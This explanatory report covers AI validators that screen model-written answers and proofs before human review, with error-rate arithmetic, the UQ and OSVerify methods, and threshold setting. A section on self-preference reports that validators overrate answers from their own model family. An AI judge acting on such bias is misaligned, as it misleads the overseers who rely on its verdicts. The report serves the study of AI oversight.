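# Human Review of Model-Generated Answers with AI Validators

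## The review pipeline and its basic measures

Human review with AI validators is a way to check AI models' answers. One model, the generator, writes an answer. A second AI tool, the validator, judges that answer without an answer key. A person, the reviewer, then confirms or rejects it. Researchers have built such pipelines for mathematical proofs, questions nobody has answered yet, and fact-checking chatbot responses, all of which lack an automatic test for whether an answer is right.

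One reason to build AI validators is that qualified people run out of time to review answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers of mathematical results from an unreleased model, in 372 groups and drawn from about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for frontier mathematics.

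When a proof has no certificate, someone has to read it, which is slow. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, wrote that a model's solution may be correct and contain new ideas, but that reading it can still be "an exceptionally unpleasant and time-consuming process". DeMillo and Lipton (2026) are harsher in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They call the release pollution and expect that people won't be able to separate signal from noise fast enough to keep up.

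Reviewers are short of time, and some answers are also too hard for them to judge. OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems in February 2026 and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Reviewers also make mistakes on material below research level. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid online raters judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and they were right 75.1% of the time on average. Sometimes reviewers also lack the materials they need. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research with some autonomy and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

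### Three uses of a validator

Suppose the generator writes a proof of an open conjecture that runs to several pages. The validator receives the problem and the proof and returns a verdict of pass or reject, often with reasons. In the simplest pipeline, a rejection is final and nobody reads the proof. If the proof passes, the reviewer reads it and makes the final decision. This arrangement is called **screening**, and Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) study it in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*.

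A pass means little more than that the answer is worth an expert's time. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, uses the word "validator" rather than "judge" or "verifier" because the tool mainly rules out false answers and cannot prove an answer correct. The reviewer can still catch an invalid answer that passes, but nobody reads the answers that the validator rejects, so a valid one among them goes unnoticed.

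Under **routing**, the AI decides some cases and people decide the rest. Usually, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold. Jain and colleagues call this hybridization. No one reviews the AI's confident mistakes, whether it wrongly approved an answer or wrongly rejected one, so the scheme's quality depends on how well the AI's confidence matches its accuracy.

Under **assistance**, a person decides every case with AI help. The help may be a critique (an AI-written statement of what is wrong with the answer), a set of search results or a suggested verdict. The mathematician Najib Idrissi describes working this way in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). Idrissi asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads it critically. For Idrissi, the models' agreement does not settle anything, but their objections often save time.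 Assistance leaves the number of answers to read unchanged. It may make each reading quicker or more accurate, but a bad suggestion may make it worse.

The uses combine. Jain and colleagues first routed the AI's low-confidence cases to people and then gave those people an AI assistant.

### Measuring a validator

Suppose a generator produces 100 answers, of which 20 are valid, and a validator sorts them as follows.

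| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Invalid answers | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- The **base rate** is the share of valid answers before any checking: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The **false rejection rate** (FNR) is the share of valid answers that the validator rejects: 2 of 20, or 10%.
- **Recall** is one minus that rate: 90%.
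- The **true rejection rate** (TNR) is the share of invalid answers that the validator rejects: 60 of 80, or 75%.
- **Precision** is the share of passed answers that are valid: 18 of 38, or 47%.

With screening, the reviewer reads 38 answers instead of 100 and can find 18 of the 20 valid ones.

The FNR and the TNR each use a single row of the table, so they stay the same when the mix of valid and invalid answers changes, provided the answers remain similar in kind. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with the base rate even if the validator does not change.

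Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the answers are invalid. The validator in the table gives the right verdict on 78 of 100 answers, but a tool that rejected every answer would be right on 80 while finding no valid ones. Nie and colleagues raise this objection for settings where valid answers are rare, and the UQ paper contains a real example. Its most precise validator reached 85.4% accuracy on 500 answers to very hard exam questions with known solutions. The published percentages imply that 65 of those answers were valid, so rejecting all 500 would have reached 87%.

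Error rates with the same name may not be comparable across papers, because papers differ in what they count as a positive case and in the denominators they use. FNR (false negative rate) and TNR (true negative rate) treat a valid answer as the positive case. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI tools that look for mistakes in scientific papers, treats a reported mistake as the positive case. A complaint about sound work is therefore a false positive there, whereas the rejection of a sound answer is a false negative in the one-sided verification paper. The false-positive rate in the peer-review benchmark is also a share of the flags raised on clean papers, not a share of the clean papers.

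### Discovery and quality control

The pipeline's purpose determines which error matters more. In a **discovery** setting, such as a search for proofs of open conjectures, valid answers are rare and rejecting one is a serious error. Nie, Ye and colleagues therefore first cap the FNR, for instance at 5%, and then try to reject as many invalid answers as possible.

In a **quality-control** setting, most answers are fine, and the main concern is an error that gets through. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives an example with verifiers that judge whether an AI agent operating a computer has completed its task. A false positive here is a failed run counted as a success. When an AI research agent tried to improve on the best human-designed verifier, it had to do so without raising the false positive rate. The setting can also change what counts as invalid. Nie and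 colleagues point out that a minor error that is acceptable in a proof sketch could lead to a severe accident in production.

The validator from the table can also be used in quality control, where 960 of 1,000 answers are valid in this example. With the same error rates, it passes 864 valid answers and 10 invalid ones, and rejects 96 valid answers and 30 invalid ones. Its precision rises from 47% to almost 99%, but passing every answer would give 96%. It still passes a quarter of the invalid answers, and about three quarters of the answers it rejects are valid.

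Screening makes little sense on these numbers. The reviewer would read 874 passed answers to find ten errors, and 96 good answers would be discarded. It would make more sense for the reviewer to read the 126 rejected answers and release the rest unread, which is a form of routing. That would reduce the share of errors among the unread answers to about 1.1%, which may be low enough for a film-recommendation service but probably not for drug dosages. The same tool had worked fairly well in discovery, where it cut the reading by 62% and lost two valid answers out of 20.

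Two validators from the UQ experiments illustrate the choice. Both ran on 2025 models, and the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Lenient validator | Strict validator |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.9% | 24.6% |
| Precision | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| Answers passed, of 500 | 441 | 40 |
| Valid answers passed, of 65 | 63 | 16 |
| Invalid answers passed, of 435 | 378 | 24 |

The lenient validator was one model with a bare prompt, and the strict one required two models to agree over several rounds of checks. The lenient validator is nearly useless for quality control because it accepts 378 of 435 invalid answers, while the strict one accepts only 24. But the strict validator also rejects three quarters of the valid answers, which makes it a poor filter for discoveries.

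People working on discovery disagree about how lenient a validator should be. The UQ paper puts precision ahead of recall, even though valid answers to unsolved questions are very rare. It argues that hard questions often look easy, so models approve wrong answers that seem promising, and each one takes up an expert's time. The one-sided verification paper, which came a year later and shares its first author with UQ, puts recall first. Both positions are defensible. On the UQ numbers, going from the strict validator to the lenient one requires 401 more readings and yields 47 more valid answers, or between eight and nine readings for each. That would be worthwhile for someone seeking a proof of a famous conjecture, but perhaps not for someone asking volunteers to grade answers on a website.

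### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

A reviewer who sees the AI's output can adopt its errors, so the reviewer is not always the fixed and reliable judge assumed so far. **Over-reliance** means following the AI when it is wrong, and **under-reliance** means ignoring it when it is right. Both are obvious risks in assistance, but they can also arise in screening. For example, a reviewer who knows that an answer has already passed a check may read it less carefully.

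A human-AI combination shows **complementarity** when it is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. An assistant can help a person without meeting this standard, for example by raising their accuracy from 75% to 85% when the AI alone reaches 88%. Jain and colleagues, drawing on a review by Vaccaro and others, warn that human-AI teams often do worse than one party acting alone. Their own fact-checking study achieved complementarity. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6%, while routing between them reached 89.3%. This modest gain over the AI depended on people being more accurate than the AI in cases where the AI had low confidence.

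### More answers and harder answers

**Scalable oversight** refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. Developers train models partly on human judgments, and if those judgments are unreliable, training may reward answers that only look good. Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight". Jain and colleagues explain that "scalable" can also refer to checking a large number of inputs, which is a different problem.

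The obstacle to correct review is volume if the reviewer would reach the right verdict with unlimited time, and difficulty otherwise. Screening helps only with volume, because it reduces the number of answers to review without making the reviewer better at judging them. Routing can take a hard case away from a person who would have misjudged it, but then no person has checked it. Assistance lets people check harder answers only if it raises their accuracy on cases they would otherwise get wrong, and tripling the number of answers reviewed per day does not show that it does.

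Review can still be difficult when people have much less to check. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with complete Lean proofs. The computer-checked proofs came to 20.6 megabytes. People had to audit only the formal statements, which were 379 times smaller at 55.6 kilobytes, to make sure that each one expressed the intended question. But the statements contained 218 custom-made definitions that only experts could assess, and four weeks after publication mathematicians were still disputing whether one of the ten results meant what it was claimed to mean.

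## Building a validator without an answer key

Developers build validators because they expect checking an answer to be easier than producing one, even without an answer key. In Sudoku, for example, filling in the grid can take a long search, but anyone can check a filled grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes. Checking is less obviously easier for a research-level proof or a question about the history of Swedish roads.

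### Is checking easier than answering?

Nie and colleagues tested this expectation before they built the UQ validators. They drew 500 questions at random, excluding multiple-choice ones, from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that subject experts wrote to challenge AI models. Models of increasing strength, including OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, answered the questions, then judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key. The strongest, o3, answered about 20% of the questions correctly, while about 65% of its verdicts were right. Validation accuracy also rose faster with model strength than answer accuracy did.

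The gap between 20% and 65% does not show that o3 was better at checking than at answering, because the two percentages are not directly comparable. A guess at an open-ended question is almost never right, while a random verdict of right or wrong is correct about half the time. Even the strongest model was also wrong about 80% of the time, so a tool that rejected every answer would have been right on at least 80% of them, beating o3's 65%.

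A more informative test is whether a validator passes valid answers more often than invalid ones. Both rates can be calculated from the published percentages for a later test on 65 valid and 435 invalid answers. When the prompt simply asked whether the answer was correct, o3 passed 78% of the valid answers and 45% of the invalid ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a weaker model from the same year, passed 91% and 89%, so its verdicts barely distinguished valid answers from invalid ones. o3 had some ability to check answers without a key, but it was far from reliable.

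In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that avoids the trap. Their "verifier gain" is the validator's precision minus the generator's accuracy, or how much more often the passed answers are correct than the unfiltered ones. In the UQ test, 13% of the answers were valid, so o3 with the bare prompt gained about eight points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.3. Verifier gain also predicted how much a system improves when the generator keeps trying until the validator passes an answer.

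The gain depends heavily on the task. Lu and colleagues ran 37 models on nine benchmarks and found the largest gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Gains were smaller on questions of general or scientific knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. For example, a model that lacks the facts to name the right enzyme can't recognise it in an answer either. Matrix multiplication, although it is mathematics, also offers no shortcut for the checker.

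A developer also can't choose a validator just by picking the model that solves the most problems. In the UQ experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but was the worse validator. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 model configurations as provers and as checkers on the same 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Better provers tended to reject more of the invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match), but they also tended to reject more of the valid ones (a correlation of −0.49 with the share accepted), so skill at proving was a poor predictor of overall skill at checking.

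### How the UQ validators work

The UQ validators come from three layers of choices: what to ask the model, how often to ask, and how to combine the verdicts. There are three kinds of check:

- **Correctness.** The model judges whether the answer is accurate and complete.
- **Fact and logic check.** The model looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors within the answer.
- **Cycle consistency.** The model reads the answer, works out what question it would be answering, and compares that with the real question. If the question asks for a proof for all whole numbers and the answer only covers even ones, the reconstructed question will be too narrow.

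A single verdict from a model is unreliable because the model can pass an answer on one run and reject it on the next, even with the same prompt. A validator can therefore sample several independent verdicts, or show the model its own verdict and ask it to reconsider, a method Nie and colleagues call iterated reflection.

The last layer turns these verdicts into one decision. Under majority voting, an answer passes if more than half of the verdicts are positive. Under unanimous voting, a single negative verdict rejects it. A staged pipeline runs the checks in order, and an answer must pass each stage to reach the next.

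The standard UQ validator is a three-stage pipeline that runs on o3. It checks an answer for cycle consistency, then for facts and logic, and then for correctness. It runs each check three times, and the answer must pass all nine runs. The strictest version runs the pipeline on both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and accepts an answer only if it passes on both.

These checks are deliberately general because the UQ questions range from number theory to half-remembered science fiction stories. A validator for one field can do better, for instance by running a program against difficult test cases or checking that the units in a physics calculation agree. The models in these general checks reason about an answer but don't search the web, so the pipeline let through answers that cited nonexistent references.

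### Testing on questions with known answers

No one can score a validator on unsolved questions, because no one knows which answers are right. Nie and colleagues therefore used Humanity's Last Exam as a surrogate, since it is similarly difficult but has an answer key. Five models supplied 100 answers each. The validators judged these 500 answers without the key, which the researchers then used to score the verdicts. The main results, in per cent, were as follows.

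| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, bare prompt | 21.6 | 13.3 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini, staged pipeline | 34.4 | 15.8 | 93.9 |
| o3, bare prompt | 58.1 | 20.7 | 78.5 |
| o3, correctness check | 70.6 | 22.0 | 50.0 |
| o3, five correctness checks, majority | 73.2 | 25.9 | 56.9 |
| o3, five correctness checks, unanimous | 83.8 | 26.5 | 13.9 |
| o3, staged pipeline, each check once | 75.4 | 24.0 | 42.0 |
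| o3, staged pipeline, each check three times | 81.7 | 31.0 | 34.4 |
| o3, staged pipeline, five iterations | 81.5 | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Five models, correctness check, majority | 45.0 | 18.0 | 90.8 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, staged pipeline, both must pass | 85.4 | 40.0 | 24.6 |

The bottom row is the strict validator from the first section. A validator that rejected every answer would have been more accurate than any of these, so the accuracy column mostly reflects how many answers each one rejects.

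Counts worked out from the other two columns help show whether a validator is better or merely stricter. When answers had to pass all five of o3's correctness checks, 25 invalid answers passed, about as many as the 24 that passed the two-model pipeline. But only nine valid answers passed the five checks, compared with 16 in the pipeline, so combining different checks and different models did more than make the validator stricter. Adding models didn't help by itself. A majority vote of five models had lower precision than o3 alone with the same prompt, probably because the weaker models outvoted o3.

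Making a validator stricter did not reliably raise its precision. When the o3 pipeline went from three iterations to five, the number of valid answers that passed fell from 22 to 16, while the number of invalid ones fell only from 49 to 45. These numbers are small, so the difference could partly be luck. Another plausible reason is that if the model cannot detect what is wrong with an answer, asking it again won't help much, while every extra round gives a valid answer another chance to fail. The UQ validators also produce a verdict, not a score, so users cannot adjust a threshold to trade recall for precision smoothly. Nie and colleagues call such control an open problem.

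To see how far these results carry over to unsolved questions, the researchers applied the same validators to 30 Stack Exchange questions that had accepted answers. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. *HLE-Verified* (2026) also audited Humanity's Last Exam and found that some reference answers were wrong or uncertain, and that the accompanying explanations had even more problems. With only 65 valid answers in the test, a few errors in the answer key could noticeably shift precision and recall.

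The researchers also had people check the validator's verdicts on 25 of the unsolved questions. People and the validator agreed on 92% to 100% of answers, depending on which model wrote them. But only one of the 100 answers was correct, so they mostly agreed in rejecting wrong answers. The correct answer came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote the only three answers that passed. Its answers therefore most needed careful checking, but the reviewers found the validator's reasoning sound for only 76% of them, compared with 96% or more for the other models.

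### Validators and their own answers

Simple validators in the UQ test passed too many answers, and often overrated answers from their own developer's models the most. Nie and colleagues measured this by subtracting the true share of valid answers from the share that the validator passed. Gemini overrated its own answers far more than those of other models, OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers, and Claude overrated answers from every model. The stronger o3 showed less of this bias than o3-mini, and the staged o3 pipeline largely removed it.

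Researchers call this **self-preference**, and it is easy to mismeasure, because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may simply be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies did not separate bias from correct judgment, which is why later ones used tasks with checkable answers. The UQ test and the larger experiment by Lu and colleagues both use such tasks. Lu and colleagues found that validators accepted more wrong answers when the answers came from the same model or model family. Across families, validators also accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

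This can happen even when a model doesn't recognise its own work, because a mistake it makes when solving a problem may recur when it checks the solution. Lu and colleagues offer a second explanation for why self-checking helps newer models so little. Many of these models already check their work as they go, so another round of the same checking adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3, a Chinese model family, compared with 1% to 2% of outputs from two older families.

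The practical advice is to choose a validator from a different model family than the generator. The evidence comes from open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters on short-answer questions, so the advice may not hold as strongly for today's largest models or for long proofs. It does fit the UQ results, where the best validator combined models from two developers.

This bias also makes validators unsuitable for ranking generators. Nie and colleagues had six validators of varying strength rank five generators. Four of the five came first under at least one validator, and only the strongest pipeline reproduced the true order. A validator can reduce the number of answers people read, but a leaderboard built from its pass rates would partly reflect the choice of validator.

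### OSVerify: finding errors and judging them separately

In October 2026, Nie and colleagues, a team that partly overlaps with the one behind UQ, published OSVerify, the main method in the one-sided verification paper. OSVerify gives each solution a rejection score, which lets users adjust how strict the validator is. The UQ validators lacked such a setting. The simplest score comes from voting and is the share of "reject" verdicts among many sampled for the whole solution. Anyone who wants to keep more valid solutions can require a higher share before rejecting.

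Adding votes soon stops improving the validator. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and an FNR of at most 5%, the TNR stayed at about 36% on research-level problems and fell from 41% to 40% on competition problems when the number of votes rose from 16 to 64. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a solution, but they don't help it detect errors it usually misses.

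OSVerify instead splits the work into two jobs, on the theory that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. A **proposer** looks for anything that might be wrong, and an **error judge** then decides whether each objection is real and serious. The paper calls the error judge the "error validator", but this report uses "validator" only for the whole tool.

The proposer first reads the whole solution and lists possible errors. It then splits the solution into two consecutive parts, focuses on each in turn, and splits those parts again. Two rounds of splitting give it up to seven overlapping pieces to examine: the whole, two halves and four quarters. It sees the full solution each time, because a step can look unjustified without an earlier definition. Examining large pieces reveals flaws in the overall argument, such as a missing case, while examining small ones focuses attention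 on single steps.

This search produces many false alarms. The error judge therefore takes one proposed error at a time, together with the problem and the full solution, and returns one of three verdicts: the error is not real, it is real but minor, or it is substantial enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify asks for this verdict 16 times per error. The share of "substantial" verdicts is that error's score, and the solution's score is the highest among its errors:

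*score of a solution = max over proposed errors of P(the error is judged substantial)*

Suppose the proposer raises three objections to a proof, and the error judge rates them substantial in 1, 4 and 15 of 16 runs, respectively. The proof's score is the highest of these fractions, 15/16 or about 0.94, and the validator rejects it at any threshold up to that value. Taking the maximum makes sense because one fatal error invalidates a proof, however good the rest is. Averaging would let the two weak objections offset the strong one. However, each additional objection to a valid proof is another chance for a false alarm to score highly, so the method relies on an error judge that can dismiss bad objections.

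OSVerify doesn't need an answer key when in use, but Nie and colleagues relied on reference answers to train its error judge for this task. They collected 1,687 proposed errors from mathematical solutions and labeled every proposed error in a valid solution as not substantial. For invalid solutions, an untrained copy of the judge voted five times on each proposed error with access to the reference answer. They added a proposed error to the training set as a real error only if it received at least three "substantial" votes. The model then judged each example eight times without the reference answer, and training reinforced the verdicts that matched the label.

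The table shows the TNR in per cent when the FNR is at most 5%, with gpt-oss-120b as the only model used. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems. FirstProof-Eval contains 94 solutions to the 20 research-level problems of First Proof, a project that tests AI on questions from working mathematicians.

| Test set (valid/invalid solutions) | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained error judge |
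|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (50/58) | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify (37/163) | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval (35/59) | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

On FirstProof-Eval, voting would leave a reviewer with about 38 of the 59 invalid solutions, OSVerify with about 25, and the trained version with about 22. How much work this saves per valid solution also depends on how rare valid solutions are. When both methods were allowed about 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per Putnam solution, voting reached a TNR of 41% and untrained OSVerify 86%, so the gain doesn't come only from using more computing power.

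The exact figures call for caution. With 35 valid solutions, an FNR of at most 5% allows only one false rejection, so one unusual proof can change the result considerably. The researchers also chose the thresholds for the main table on the same solutions that they scored, which makes any method look better than it is. In a fairer check on Putnam problems, they chose the threshold on 100 other valid solutions, and OSVerify rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. They found no usable threshold for voting, which rejected nothing. No such check exists for the research-level problems.

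A validator might also do well on Putnam100 partly by recognizing writing style, because all the valid solutions are official ones from the competition's archive and all the invalid ones come from AI models. The training data also included Putnam solutions. These factors may help explain why training added 19 points on Putnam100 but only four on FirstProof-Eval, where people and models both contributed solutions. The four-point gain means the validator caught two or three more invalid proofs.

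Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models for these tests because they wanted to study proofs that a validator couldn't have written, and the newest models might solve the problems outright. This makes the experiment a reasonable imitation of research at the edge of a model's ability, but the error rates are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would perform with the same method.

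OSVerify also cannot reject a solution for an error that the proposer never raised. The untrained version had already reached this ceiling on Hard2Verify, so training did not help there. A different way of searching for errors raised the ceiling. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite a proof as a series of small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. This keeps each check short even in a long proof, and the method found clearly more of the known errors in published papers than a model that read them whole. When Nie and colleagues used this method as the proposer and kept their own error judge, the TNR on Hard2Verify rose to 94.4% at the same FNR limit.

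### Error rates of newer validators

Newer models are better at checking proofs but still make frequent errors. In July 2026, Kong and colleagues published a test with 888 AI-written proofs in university mathematics, which experts had labelled valid or invalid. Each model judged every proof without a reference solution. The figures below show the percentage of correct verdicts for some of the models.

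| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 |

GPT-5.5 has the most balanced record, but it rejects 21% of valid proofs, far too many for a search for rare discoveries. Only three of the 11 configurations rejected fewer than 5% of valid proofs, and those three caught just 38% or 39% of the invalid ones. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.8 did no better than the much weaker gpt-oss-120b. The test is harder than ordinary work, because the researchers kept proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed and dropped the obvious cases. They also ran each model with a single prompt, without the kind of pipeline described above.

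GPT-5.5 rejected nearly all of these valid proofs because it was too strict, treating customary omissions or harmless notation as real errors. The invalid proofs it accepted mostly contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument, which a reader has to follow as a whole to notice. When Kong and colleagues also required the explanation for a rejection to match the experts' account, GPT-5.5's TNR fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. About a quarter of its rejections of invalid proofs would therefore have pointed a reviewer to the wrong place or missed part of the problem.

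Specialised training helped here too. Kong and colleagues trained a small model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, on about 2,000 expert annotations. Because most of the annotated proofs were invalid, the model at first rejected too many valid ones, accepting only 57%. The researchers then used the experts' suggestions to repair faulty proofs and added them as valid examples, which raised acceptance to 81%. They also tried accepting a proof only when eight separate passes all accepted it. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected (the TNR) from 77% to 85% and lowered acceptance of valid proofs by only two points. On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 63% of the valid ones and rejected 80% of the invalid ones. The trained model was not trained on these proofs, but it may have been trained on others for the same problems.

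Unanimity worked well for this validator, although it had failed in other tests. When Nie and colleagues let a single "reject" among 16 votes decide, the FNR exceeded even a 10% limit on both Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. Whether the rule works probably depends on how often the model raises a false alarm on a valid proof. A developer can ask the model many times and act on any objection if false alarms are rare; otherwise, almost every proof will eventually fail.

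*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes another system that confirms a suspected error before rejecting a proof. The system checks research proofs step by step. In a test, it caught all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of 11 valid ones. It stopped on the other three because they relied on unstated conventions, but it accepted one of them once it had a reference solution. Models that judged the whole proof at once accepted some flawed proofs on every run. This agrees with the plateau in voting, but 21 proofs are too few for a reliable error rate.

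A validator's task is much easier when it has an answer key. In *TCS-Bench*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for proofs in theoretical computer science that also receives the published proof. It calls Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, four times and accepts a proof if at least three of the results are positive. It agreed with human experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, half of which were correct, though it is unclear from the paper whether those proofs were also used to tune the prompt. The cheap model with a reference proof did better than GPT-5.5 without one, although the comparison is inexact because the other tests used different proofs.

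## Setting the threshold and counting the human work

OSVerify gives every answer a rejection score, and a team has to choose the threshold at which the validator rejects an answer. A lower threshold leaves people fewer answers to read but rejects more valid ones. To compare thresholds, a team needs to know how many answers people will read for each valid one they find.

### Answers read per valid answer found

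Suppose a generator writes *N* answers, and a share *p* of them (the base rate) is valid. The validator passes *pN*(1 − FNR) valid answers. It also passes (1 − *p*)*N*(1 − TNR) invalid ones, which the reviewer reads without finding anything. Adding the two numbers and dividing by the first gives the review cost that Nie and colleagues set out to reduce:

*answers read per valid answer found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))*

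The 1 is the valid answer, and the fraction is the number of invalid answers the reviewer reads to find it. The expression equals one divided by the precision, but this form separates the validator's error rates from the rarity of valid answers.

If 20 of 1,000 answers (2%) are valid, a reviewer without a validator reads 50 answers for each valid one. A validator with an FNR of 5% passes 19 of the 20, and its TNR determines how many invalid answers it also passes. In the table, 35.9% and 58% are the TNRs that voting and OSVerify reached on research-level proofs, and 90% is about what OSVerify reached on competition problems after training.

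| TNR | Invalid answers read | All answers read | Answers read per valid one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validator | 980 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 35.9% | 628 | 647 | 34 |
| 58% | 412 | 431 | 23 |
| 90% | 98 | 117 | 6 |

Each percentage point of TNR saves about half a reading per valid answer here, so each point removes a larger share of the remaining work as TNR rises. Going from 90% to 95% would cut that work from about six readings per valid answer to fewer than four.

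A validator probably reduces a reviewer's hours by less than it reduces the number of answers they read. A reviewer may dismiss a nonsensical proof within a minute, but the invalid proofs that get past a validator tend to be convincing and so take longer to check. The formula counts each as one reading. It also assumes that the reviewer recognises a valid answer when they read it.

The next table shows the cost at three base rates, again with an FNR of 5%.

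| Base rate | No validator | TNR 35.9% | TNR 58% | TNR 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 2% | 50 | 34 | 23 | 6 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 338 | 222 | 54 |

When valid answers are rare, a validator divides the number of answers people must read to find a valid one by a nearly fixed factor, (1 − FNR)/(1 − TNR). The factor is about 2.3 at a TNR of 58% and 9.5 at 90%. Because the factor barely changes with the base rate, people must read about ten times as many answers if the base rate falls to a tenth of its value, with or without the validator. To keep the number at 23 when the base rate drops from 2% to 0.2%, the validator would have to pass only 4% of the invalid answers instead of 42%. Such low base rates are realistic, since only one of the 100 answers that people checked in the UQ study was correct. Harder problems may also increase the reading, both by making valid answers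 rarer and by making errors harder to detect.

### Capping the false rejection rate first

The number of readings per valid answer found is a poor guide to the threshold on its own, because it leaves out the valid answers that the validator rejects. At a base rate of 2%, the strict UQ validator from the first section would require about 12 readings per valid answer found, and the lenient one about 45. But the strict validator would pass only five of the 20 valid answers, while the lenient one would pass 19. A team that only minimised readings per valid answer would choose the strict validator and miss three quarters of the valid answers.

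This is why Nie and colleagues cap the FNR and then choose the threshold with the highest TNR within that cap. The rule follows an approach that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed for hypothesis tests in 1933.

A developer needs only valid answers to find this threshold. Suppose the developer has 40 known-valid answers and a cap of 5%, which allows two rejections. The developer ranks the answers by rejection score and sets the threshold just above the third-highest score. A lower threshold would reject a third valid answer, and a higher one would let more invalid answers through. A score based on 16 votes has only 17 possible values, so several valid answers may tie, and the developer may have to settle for fewer rejections than the cap allows.

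How much reading a looser cap saves depends on the validator. Nie and colleagues published results for caps of 0%, 5% and 10%. For OSVerify on research-level proofs with a 2% base rate, these results imply about 25, 23 and 22 readings per valid answer, so there is little reason to accept a 10% loss. For voting, going from 5% to 10% would save more, reducing the readings from 34 to 29. A cap of zero is unstable because a single valid proof with an unluckily low score sets the threshold for all the others. When the researchers repeatedly resampled OSVerify's recorded verdicts, its TNR under that cap had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

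### Estimating the false rejection rate

A screening pipeline produces no evidence about its own FNR, because nobody reads the answers it rejects. Having people read a sample of them works badly when valid answers are rare. With a TNR of 58%, the validator in the example rejects 569 answers, one of which is valid. If a reviewer reads 100 of these at random and finds no valid ones, the 569 could still contain as many as 15 at 95% confidence. Since 19 valid answers passed, the FNR could be as high as 44%. The reviewer therefore couldn't tell an excellent validator from one that rejects nearly half of the valid answers.

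The TNR is much easier to estimate, because almost every answer is invalid. The validator in the example rejects 56.9% of all answers, which is close to its true TNR of 58%.

A developer can estimate the FNR by running the validator on answers that experts have confirmed. If the true FNR were 5%, the chance of seeing no rejections among 59 valid answers would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A developer who sees none can say with 95% confidence that the FNR is below about 5%. If there is one rejection, reaching the same conclusion takes 93 answers, and if there are two, it takes 124. Showing that the FNR is below 1% takes 299 answers with no rejections. At the same confidence level, one rejection among the 35 valid solutions in FirstProof-Eval is compatible with a true FNR of up to 13%.

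These numbers hold only if the known-valid answers resemble the valid answers the generator will produce. Official competition solutions are polished, and a validator may be more likely to reject a correct but awkwardly written AI proof. Past discoveries from the same pipeline are closer in style, but an earlier validator has already passed them, so the FNR measured on them is probably too low. The least biased source is a random sample of unscreened answers read by reviewers, but at a base rate of 2%, finding 59 valid ones would take about 2,950 readings.

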